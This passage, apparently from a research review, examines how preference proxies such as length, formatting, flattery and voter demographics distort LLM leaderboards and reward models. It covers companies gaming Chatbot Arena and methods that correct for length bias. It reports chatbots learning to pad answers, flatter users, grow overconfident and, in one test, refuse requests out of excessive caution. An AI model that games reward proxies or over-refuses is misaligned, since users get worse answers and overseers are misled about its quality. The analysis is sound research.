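If one answer in every pair were clearly more verbose, a score of 0.30 would mean the rater chose it 65% of the time, and 0.37 would mean 68.5%. Expertise therefore reduced the preference for verbose answers only slightly. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment also preferred longer documents.

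Results differed more between datasets, each with its own prompts, answers and voters, than between expert and non-expert raters. In public Arena data, Findeis and colleagues measured only 0.16 for verbosity and 0.17 for structured formatting. As with style control, these are only correlations.

### Age, country and education

Age may divide people's preferences more than politics or ethnicity does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. Each person talked with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose between them. The study covered 28 models, and the researchers adjusted the overall ranking to match census data.

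On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries.

Many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a few votes could move one several places. But each demographic group judged a similar number of pairs, so chance can't easily explain why age had about twice the effect of politics. A change in rank also doesn't show which features the age groups disagree about. Older people may dislike something about Magistral's style, or they may ask about subjects it handles less well.

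People also ranked models differently depending on what they were asked to judge. Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. People who vote for a model may therefore have no opinion on whether it is more trustworthy.

These differences matter for leaderboards that don't balance their voters. Scale AI reports that users of its SEAL Showdown leaderboard have a median age of 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over. Most have a college degree (88.6%). About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale AI combined all these users' votes when it found that much longer answers usually win.

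Suppose people under 55 chose the longer answer 60% of the time and older people chose it 40% of the time. With Scale AI's mix of ages, longer answers would win 58.5% of votes. If a third of voters were 55 or over, they would win 53.3%. Either average would mislead a developer whose users are mainly retired, because those users would more often choose the shorter answer.

Scale AI's users also liked formatted answers. OpenAI's o3 model often returned text without headings or bullet points, and controlling for formatting alone moved it from 9th place to 5th. The same correction would work less well for raters who like formatting more or less than these users do.

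There is less evidence about language and country. Scale AI's users write 64.8% of their prompts in English, so even a strong preference among speakers of a less common language would hardly affect the overall result. Of the three datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, the one with raters from five countries showed a much weaker preference for agreeable answers, but its prompts and answers were also different.

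### Rankings for individual users

If groups disagree, individuals may disagree even more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked up to 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.43 with Elo ratings, the chess system that adds or subtracts points after every result.

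Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings don't reflect most users' preferences, but noise could explain much of this result. The average user asked about 59 questions and compared two of the 20 models each time, so each model appeared about six times per user. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If all users had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one would still be only about 0.5, not far above the Elo figure.

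The Bradley–Terry result is probably even noisier, because the standard calculation can give an extreme score to a model that won or lost all of its few votes. Elo moves every model only gradually from the same starting point. If people's tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero.

A better test would be to split each user's votes in half and rank the models separately from each half. If personal tastes are stable, a user's two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble other users' rankings.

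### Whose opinions reward models reflect

Developers often use a reward model without knowing who supplied its training data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) tested whose opinions seven open reward models favour. One test used questions from American opinion surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

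The ranking of groups by how closely a model matched their opinions was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but much lower for ethnic groups (0.30). Overall, the models came closest to the opinions of people in the American South with less formal education. Adding text to the prompt to steer a model towards a particular group did not remove these biases.

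The similarity suggests that a developer can't avoid such biases just by switching to another reward model. But the study doesn't show that the original raters held these opinions, since a reward model also inherits patterns from the language model it's built on. The percentages also depend on how widely a model's scores vary. If the scores are far apart, nearly all the weight goes to one answer, while real groups are usually divided.

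Yang's results are about opinions, not style. A reward model that matches a group's views on science may not match the group's preferences for length or tone, so developers would have to test those preferences separately.

### Model judges and reward models as raters

Replacing human raters with a language model also changes the rater population. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people, reward models and model judges on the same pairs. The paper studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness.

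For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to contain more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that general effects of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The other raters were four open reward models trained on the same preference data and three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

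The model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. With 100 pairs, the figure for people has a margin of error of about 10 points, too small to explain the gap. The reward models preferred the flattering answer about as often as people did, so a result for one kind of automatic rater may not apply to another.

Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. On list formatting, they differed in only about 15% of pairs. The automatic raters chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, so people must usually have preferred it too. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model. Using that reward model to pick the best of several drafts would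 therefore tend to select drafts with more of the features that these people slightly disliked.

Overall, the automatic raters disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For comparison, a single crowdworker in AlpacaEval's data disagreed with the majority of three others in about 34% of cases. Averaging many ratings partly cancels out people's disagreements, but it does not remove a bias that the models share.

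The edits didn't always isolate length either. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long version also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, and it uses much harder language. A rater who preferred either version might have been responding to its facts or vocabulary instead of its length.

### Seven readers and a model judge

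Ratings of fiction often can't be checked against a correct answer. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared a model judge with seven undergraduate readers on 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and one from a model that usually doesn't. The pairings were GPT-5 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The readers and the judge assessed qualities such as authenticity, empathy and engagement.

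The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher overall in 59 of the 60 pairs (98%), while the readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts pairs and the other counts votes. If each reader had independently preferred the reasoning story with a probability of 55.2%, a majority of the seven would have chosen it in about 61% of pairs, still far below the judge's 98%.

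Readers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in 60% to 63% of votes, but DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 in only 42.9%, a result that could be due to chance. The judge chose R1's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

The researchers chose this judge, a combination of several language models, because its scores had correlated with people's ratings at 0.646 on an earlier set of stories. Those stories varied much more in quality, and people had largely agreed about them. On the new pairs, the readers agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance. A judge that can separate good stories from bad ones may have little basis for choosing between two competent ones.

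Sentence length may explain part of the judge's preference. Its engagement scores correlated at −0.70 with average sentence length, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. Neither result shows that short sentences caused the high scores, but if they did, a developer using this judge to choose between competent drafts could be ranking them by a proxy as crude as a readability formula.

All five versions of the judge favoured the reasoning models, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. The seven readers varied widely, choosing the reasoning story in anywhere from 36.7% to 80% of pairs. Some of that spread may be noise, because readers had to pick a story even when they had no preference. If the rest reflects real differences in taste, no single score for each story could predict all seven readers' choices.

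## How the producers of the outputs change the result

A proxy can rank one model's answers well but rank a mix of answers from several models poorly. Suppose models A and B each write three answers to the same question, and a careful panel scores the quality of each answer.

| Producer | Length in words | Quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, 400, 500 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| B | 100, 150, 200 | 6, 7, 8 | **7** |

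Among answers from the same producer, a longer answer is always better. But filtering for the longest half of the pool keeps all of A's answers and none of B's, so average quality falls from 6.5 to 6.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The covariance of length and quality, which is positive when they tend to rise together, is the sum of two parts, one from differences among each producer's own outputs and one from differences between the producers' averages. In this pool the parts are 50 and −62.5, so the covariance is −12.5 and the correlation is about −0.09. A developer who tested the proxy on A alone, or on B alone, would have measured a correlation of 1.

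Best-of-n with a single model avoids the problem because every candidate comes from the same producer. Training data often has several producers. The Tülu 3 preference mixture, an open dataset that Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed, contains answers from 24 models.

Ranking each producer's answers separately works in this example. The longest answer from A and the longest from B have an average quality of 7.5. But this rule guarantees every producer a place, including bad ones. If a third producer's best and longest answer had a quality of 3, the average would drop to 6.

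### Filters that exclude some writers

When the producers are people, a filter affects whose writing a model learns from. OpenAI chose web pages for training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, using a classifier that scored how closely a page resembled a set of reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from its published description. Their version used words and short phrases to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and it was right about 92% of the time.

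The researchers then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from cities, wealthier areas and areas with more college graduates got higher scores, though each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and also where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.

The effects are larger when combined. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. But the measured features of schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

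Gururangan and colleagues had no quality ratings for the newspapers, so they couldn't check directly whether the wealthier schools' articles were better. Instead, they tried the filter on texts that people had already judged. They found no difference in scores between news from reliable and unreliable outlets. For 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks.

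The essay question affected the score much more than the essay's mark did. Essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored roughly 70 points lower than essays about advertising. A filter based on this score could remove a non-native writer's good essay because of its subject.

The scores also depended on length and style. Among the newspapers' opinion pieces, doubling the length added about 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted about 5. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues in which a banned-word filter disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. A developer who checks only a filter's average accuracy would miss these effects on whole groups of writers.

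### When producers know the proxy

A company with a model on a public leaderboard has a lot to gain from a higher rank, so it has a reason to train its model for the proxy, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A student journalist who doesn't know about the filter and gains nothing by passing it has no such reason. If training for the proxy is easier than improving quality, the proxy becomes a worse guide to quality. The leaderboard's operators may then change the proxy, and companies may train for the new one.

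Researchers in strategic classification study how people change their features when they know the rule that will score them. In a simple model, each producer has an answer of quality *q* and natural length *q* + *e*, in suitable units, where *e* is unrelated to quality. The producer can add an amount *a* of padding. Longer answers rank higher, so each unit of padding earns the producer *b*, but the padding costs *a*²/(2*g*) in total, where *g* measures how easily the producer can pad. The producer's profit, *ba* − *a*²/(2*g*), is highest when *a* = *bg*, so the final length is *q* + *e* + *bg*.

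If every producer has the same *g*, they all add the same padding. Readers get longer answers, but the ranking stays the same. If *g* varies between producers and is unrelated to *q* and *e*, the correlation between length and quality becomes

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2 + b^2\sigma_g^2}}$$

where each σ is a standard deviation. Suppose all three are 1. With no reward for length, ρ is 0.71, and the longest of 16 answers is on average 1.25 standard deviations better than a random one. With *b* = 2, ρ falls to 0.41 and the gain to 0.72. A proxy that works in a private test can therefore lose much of its value once money depends on it.

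The model assumes that padding is worthless. If producers wrote longer answers by covering more of the question, rewarding length would improve the answers as well as the scores. The model also assumes that good producers are no better at padding than bad ones. The largest AI companies may be good at both answering and padding, in which case length could remain a fair guide to quality even though everyone pads.

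### Publishing the best of many versions

A company can optimise for Chatbot Arena's votes even though the site doesn't reward any one feature directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that companies could enter unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores, and publish only the one they preferred. In the first three months of 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

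Publishing the best of *k* versions is best-of-n selection with votes as the proxy. Part of the gain is luck, because every score rests on a limited number of votes. For a model facing equally strong rivals, the standard error of the score is roughly 347/√*v* points after *v* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between the versions. The table shows the expected gain from publishing the top scorer, first for identical versions and then for versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative figure.

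| Versions tested | Identical, 3,000 votes each | Identical, 1,000 votes each | Different, 1,000 votes each | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 35 | 27 |
| 27 | 13 | 22 | 46 | **35** |
| 50 | 14 | 25 | 51 | 39 |

When new visitors vote, the whole gain from identical versions disappears, but with different versions the gain in the last column remains. A company that tests 27 different versions can therefore overtake a rival whose only entry is 30 points stronger than the company's average version, and on average it will stay ahead.

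Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these claims. It objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them. That is true, but the experiment was meant to show that a company could publish the higher of two scores that differed only by chance. With intervals this wide, two identical copies should typically finish about 12 points apart, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

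The larger dispute is over a simulation by Singh and colleagues. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. Its own simulation puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is close to the table's 14 points for identical versions, so LMArena seems to be right that luck alone adds little once a model has thousands of votes.

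*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, argues that real differences between versions are not a problem because benchmarks are partly meant to help a company choose its best model. That is reasonable if the target quality is voters' approval. If the target is correctness or usefulness, a version may win because its answers are longer or more cheerful, and new votes will only confirm that visitors like those answers.

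LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues say Cohere learned of the practice only after asking the organisers about something else. Either way, companies with more versions to test had more chances to find a popular one.

### Learning from the votes

Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt visitors send to it. When Singh and colleagues raised their number of versions from one to three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

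To estimate the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 23.5% without Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

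Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. LMArena objects that the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the actual leaderboard, because no people voted in it. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the model really improved, because a model can get better at answering open requests without learning new facts. The experiment does show that a company can benefit greatly from seeing what visitors ask, at least when a model judges the answers.

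A model's rank can also depend on which other models are in the pool. According to Singh and colleagues, the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, and it had retired a larger share of open-weight models (88%) than of proprietary ones (80%). They also simulated a ranking of four models in which the mix of questions changed over time. Removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others, because its old results still counted but came mostly from a type of question that had since become rare.

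### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta called it an experimental chat version, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version to Chatbot Arena.

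The downloadable version of Maverick ranked far lower than the one originally on the leaderboard. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces an 11 April post that put the downloadable version in 32nd place, and lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it. A developer who chose Maverick because of its original ranking would have downloaded a different, less popular model.

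In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke blames voters' taste for long, chatty answers full of emojis. Arena's own analysis supports this for length and, weakly, for cheerfulness, but it found no benefit from emojis. Style control moved the customised experimental version only from second to fifth, and Arena's later correction for tone also lowered its rank. Switching to the downloadable version lowered the rank by 30 places. The experimental version must therefore have had other advantages, some of which may have been real improvements in conversation. Correcting a score for the measured features doesn't remove all the effects of what a company did to raise it.

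In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. By 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) was treating the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Companies that give visitors early access to a model must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. If it isn't, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

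Requiring new votes removes most of the luck from a published score, and requiring identical models prevents a repeat of the Maverick case. Neither rule stops a company from choosing the version that voters like best. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Under the 2026 rules, companies can still test several versions, subject to the site's capacity, and the scores of unreleased models remain private.

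### From preference training to research papers

A style that raters favour could also spread beyond the models. Companies train models on raters' choices, people read and reuse what the models write, and some of those people may pick up the style. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined this path in their October 2026 study of the phrase "rather than" in computational linguistics.

They found the sevenfold rise by comparing 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. The phrase appeared in 36% of the older papers and 94% of the newer ones. "Instead of", which often means the same thing, became about a third less common, so a greater need to draw contrasts probably doesn't explain the rise.

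The researchers then measured how strongly raters favour the phrase. In two datasets rated by people, the phrase raised the odds that a rater chose an answer by 37% and 24%, after controlling for length. The increase was 9% in a dataset rated by GPT-4o, and in another dataset GPT-4's ratings showed no preference for it.

They also tested four reward models on 424 sentences containing "rather than". In a second version of each sentence, they replaced the "rather than" clause with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. The reward models scored the original higher in 67% to 71% of cases. This controls for length but not for the content of the clauses, which may explain the higher scores.

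Finally, the researchers had language models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows how many times "rather than" appeared per 1,000 words.

| Writer | Papers based on 2019 abstracts | Papers based on 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | **1.98** | **2.24** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
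| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The rows for Claude and Tülu are based on fewer papers, about 45 for each year. The newer commercial models used the phrase many times more often than writers did in 2019, even on the same subjects.

Tülu 3 provides the main evidence that preference training isn't the cause. Its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so the researchers could check when the habit began. For the 2019 abstracts, the rate was 0.04 after the model learned to follow instructions, 0.09 after preference training and 0.04 in the final version. For the 2026 abstracts, it fell from 0.44 to 0.22 after preference training. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that it comes from the data and training goals of commercial models, which outsiders can't inspect.

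It is also unclear whether authors picked up the phrase from reading AI text or let a model write parts of their papers. The second explanation fits the 2026 column, where Claude and the original authors used the phrase about equally often. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that many authors had substantial help from models, but they can't tell how much of any paper a model wrote. Claude drafted parts of their own paper, and they removed ten uses of "rather than" by hand. Comparing recordings of researchers answering questions at conferences before and after 2023 would better test whether people's own habits have changed.

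Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying, while the other found 8.3% of the 2026 uses and none of the 2019 uses annoying. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and both had expected the newer papers to annoy them more. Because a typical 2026 paper contains several uses, the researchers estimate that about half of the 2026 papers would annoy each of the two at least once.

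Two other readers guessed whether a person or a model had written each of several short passages. They judged passages containing "rather than" more likely to be AI writing, but neither could reliably tell passages by GPT models from passages published in 2019. A reviewer or filter that treated the phrase as a sign of AI text would therefore also penalise people who have always used it.

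## Removing a feature's influence, and what takes its place

If long answers keep ranking higher just because they are long, a developer can adjust the evaluation, change the reward, retrain the reward model, or edit it. Most published methods reduce the influence of the feature they target. But length, confidence, tone and formatting are correlated, so a chatbot trained on the corrected reward may show more of another unwanted feature.

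### Adjusting the win rate afterwards

In 2024, AlpacaEval introduced length-controlled win rates, which change only the evaluation. A judge chooses between a chatbot's answers and a fixed opponent's. As in style control, a logistic model uses these choices and the lengths of both sets of answers to estimate the effect of length. The corrected win rate is the model's prediction for answers of equal length.

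The correction can be large. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trained chatbot won 28.5% of comparisons before the correction and 19.0% after.

Like style control, this method takes away credit for useful content that needs more words, and it doesn't correct for other features, such as bold text. The chatbot also stays the same, so users still get the long answers.

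### Penalising length in the reward

To get shorter answers, a developer can subtract points from the reward model's score for every token during training. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. If the penalty is too small, the chatbot keeps padding its answers, and if it is too large, the chatbot leaves out things the user needs.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes Miao and colleagues' test of such a penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' win rates, judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the models had begun to refuse requests out of excessive caution. The evidence for the refusals is a set of examples, without a comparison with unpenalised models.

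Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, from 2025, replaces the fixed coefficient with a smooth curve of reward against length, fitted to a large set of scored answers. It then subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Lamparth and colleagues applied the method to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

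But that correlation is computed across answers to different prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose complicated questions get long answers and high scores, so that reward rises by 0.3 points per 100 tokens across the whole set but by only 0.1 among answers to the same question. Subtracting 0.3 points per 100 tokens leaves a slope of −0.2 within each question, so best-of-n starts to favour short answers.

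Before calibration, the three newest Skywork reward models in the test tended to score longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt higher, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.13. Afterwards, they tended to score shorter answers higher, with correlations from −0.07 to −0.23. When the researchers used the calibrated scores for best-of-n selection, length-controlled win rates against uncalibrated selection were significantly below 50% for two of the five reward models and significantly above it for two others, though all five were within two points of 50%. On school maths problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after calibration.

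### Separating content from length in the reward model

ODIN (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model itself to separate length from the rest of the reward. This requires only ordinary preference pairs and the lengths of the answers. The model has two outputs on a shared network, and training pushes one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other to train the chatbot.

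Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model and compared it with their own method, which changes the training data. All the chatbots in the table started from the same model and faced the same opponent.

| Reward model used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
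| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Counterfactual pairs | **32.6%** | **37.2%** | 1,118 |

ODIN halved the length of the answers but also made them worse, even after the correction for length. This is probably because useful detail usually takes extra words, so a score that has to be uncorrelated with length may also reflect detail less well. However, this was a rival team's version of ODIN on a smaller model than the original, so the result may be weak evidence of how well ODIN can work.

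### Training on counterfactual pairs

Kim and colleagues started from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers, producing about 945,000 new comparisons. Some rewrites changed an answer's length but were meant to keep its meaning, while others kept the length but removed or altered information.

Suppose a reward model scores a long answer, A, above a shorter one, B. The researchers have A cut to B's length and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, length probably decided the first result. The researchers classed a pair as biased when more than half of its rewrites reversed the result, which happened for 47% of pairs. They then trained the reward model to score B above the shortened A. They also trained it to score A above a version of the same length with worse content, so that it would still learn to score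 better content higher.

The chatbot trained on this reward model wrote answers about half as long as the ordinary chatbot's and won more often, even before the correction for length. Padding can't explain this result, which is the best in the table.

The reward model's test results are much less impressive. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is about as good as guessing. On ordinary chat it fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, it rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. At least on these pairs, the training seems to have removed the model's preference for the longer answer and left it with hardly any preference.

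It is puzzling that such a reward model could produce a better chatbot. It may score the chatbot's own answers more accurately than RewardBench's, or the automatic judge behind the win rates may have rated the shorter answers higher because of something else about them. Ratings from people would help decide between these explanations.

The method also depends on rewriting an answer without changing its meaning, which is hard when the new version is much shorter. An automatic filter rejected only about 1% of the rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini did very well or the filter was lenient. No human rater confirmed that B was better than the shortened A. Because the researchers started only from pairs in which the longer answer had won, the reversed pairs could teach the reward model to undervalue length.

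RRM, another method from 2025, makes counterfactual pairs without rewriting any text. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it pairs an answer with one written for a different prompt and labels the irrelevant answer as worse, however long it is. This encourages the reward model to use the prompt, but it can't teach the model to choose between a concise answer and a padded one when both are relevant.

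### Editing the reward model's internal signals

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a feature without retraining the reward model. For length, the inputs are maths questions with two correct answers each, one concise (171 words on average) and one verbose (477 words). The reward model turns every answer into a long list of numbers, its final internal state, from which it calculates the score. The researchers average the states for the verbose answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that tracks verbosity. For each new answer with internal state *h*, they replace *h* with

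$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which has no component along *p*. If the state were (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the edited state would be (0, 4).

The researchers tested the edit by measuring how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, both when the correct answer was concise and when it was verbose. An older model was much more accurate when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones were less accurate in that case, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias when curating the training data. The edit narrowed the gap for both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on concise answers.

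The edit also reduced a bias against hedging. Before the edit, adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

In best-of-n selection, Lamparth and colleagues found that the length edit raised length-controlled win rates for four of the five reward models, to as high as 54.4% against the unedited version. The fifth model's win rate was only 46.2%. Accuracy on school maths rose by 3.6 points with the oldest reward model and stayed within 0.2 points with the others. This was not an independent check, because three researchers worked on both papers, though they did report their own method's failure.

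The edit works only if a bias mostly follows one direction. Fein and colleagues found that it worked poorly on sycophancy and on a preference for particular models' writing styles. A reward model may have no single direction for agreeing with the user, since whether an answer agrees depends on what the user said.

### Why the correction looks perfect on the audit distribution

Lamparth and colleagues analyse a general form of correction that resembles several of these methods. Start with the audit distribution, the fixed set of outputs on which the developer tests the reward model. Linear regression on these outputs splits the reward *R* into a weighted sum of features and a remainder:

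$$R = g_1\phi_1 + g_2\phi_2 + \dots + \text{remainder}$$

Here φ₁ might be length and φ₂ confidence. Each weight *g* is how much the reward relies on that feature. The developer removes length by subtracting *g*₁φ₁ from every score.

If the developer then repeats the regression on the same outputs, length gets a weight of exactly zero and every other weight is unchanged. This is guaranteed because the remainder is uncorrelated with all the features and the subtraction doesn't change it. An audit of these weights will therefore pass regardless of how the correction affects a chatbot.

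The old weights may be wrong for the outputs that the chatbot writes after optimisation, called the policy-induced distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' data, for example, length had no clear effect on reward above 200 tokens. A developer who measured the slope of reward against length on short answers and applied that correction to 500-token answers would subtract a bonus that those answers never received. Whether a correction helps or harms can therefore depend on the choice of audit set.

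The correction can also go wrong when the weights are right everywhere, because the features are correlated in the chatbot's own answers. Suppose a reward model gives length, confident wording and accuracy a weight of 1 each, but only accuracy matters to the patient. All three are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the base model's answers. Length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

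To calculate how much training raises a feature's average, each of the three reward weights is multiplied by the correlation between its own feature and that feature. The sum of these products is then divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 2, the original reward raises average confidence by (−0.5 + 1 + 0)/2 = 0.25. If the developer removes the weight on length, the −0.5 term disappears and the increase becomes 0.50.

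| Feature | Reward weight | Average after training, original reward | Average after training, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 → 0 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Confidence | 1 → 1 | 0.25 | **0.50** |
| Accuracy | 1 → 1 | 0.65 | **0.50** |

The correction shortens the answers as intended, but it also doubles the rise in confidence and reduces the gain in accuracy. Confidence rises more, even though the reward for it hasn't changed, because rewarding length had encouraged the chatbot to hedge and the correction removed that reward.

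### Outcomes that an audit can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality rose or fell and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to true quality when the other features are held equal. The table applies their classification to the example, varying only the correlations in the base model's answers.

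| Outcome | Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| Bias substitution, neutral | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Bias substitution, harmful | −0.5 | 0.3 | **+0.25** | **−0.15** |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

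The reward model, the correction and the audit outputs are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution alone, including RewardBench accuracy, can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit output or adds more features or test pairs.

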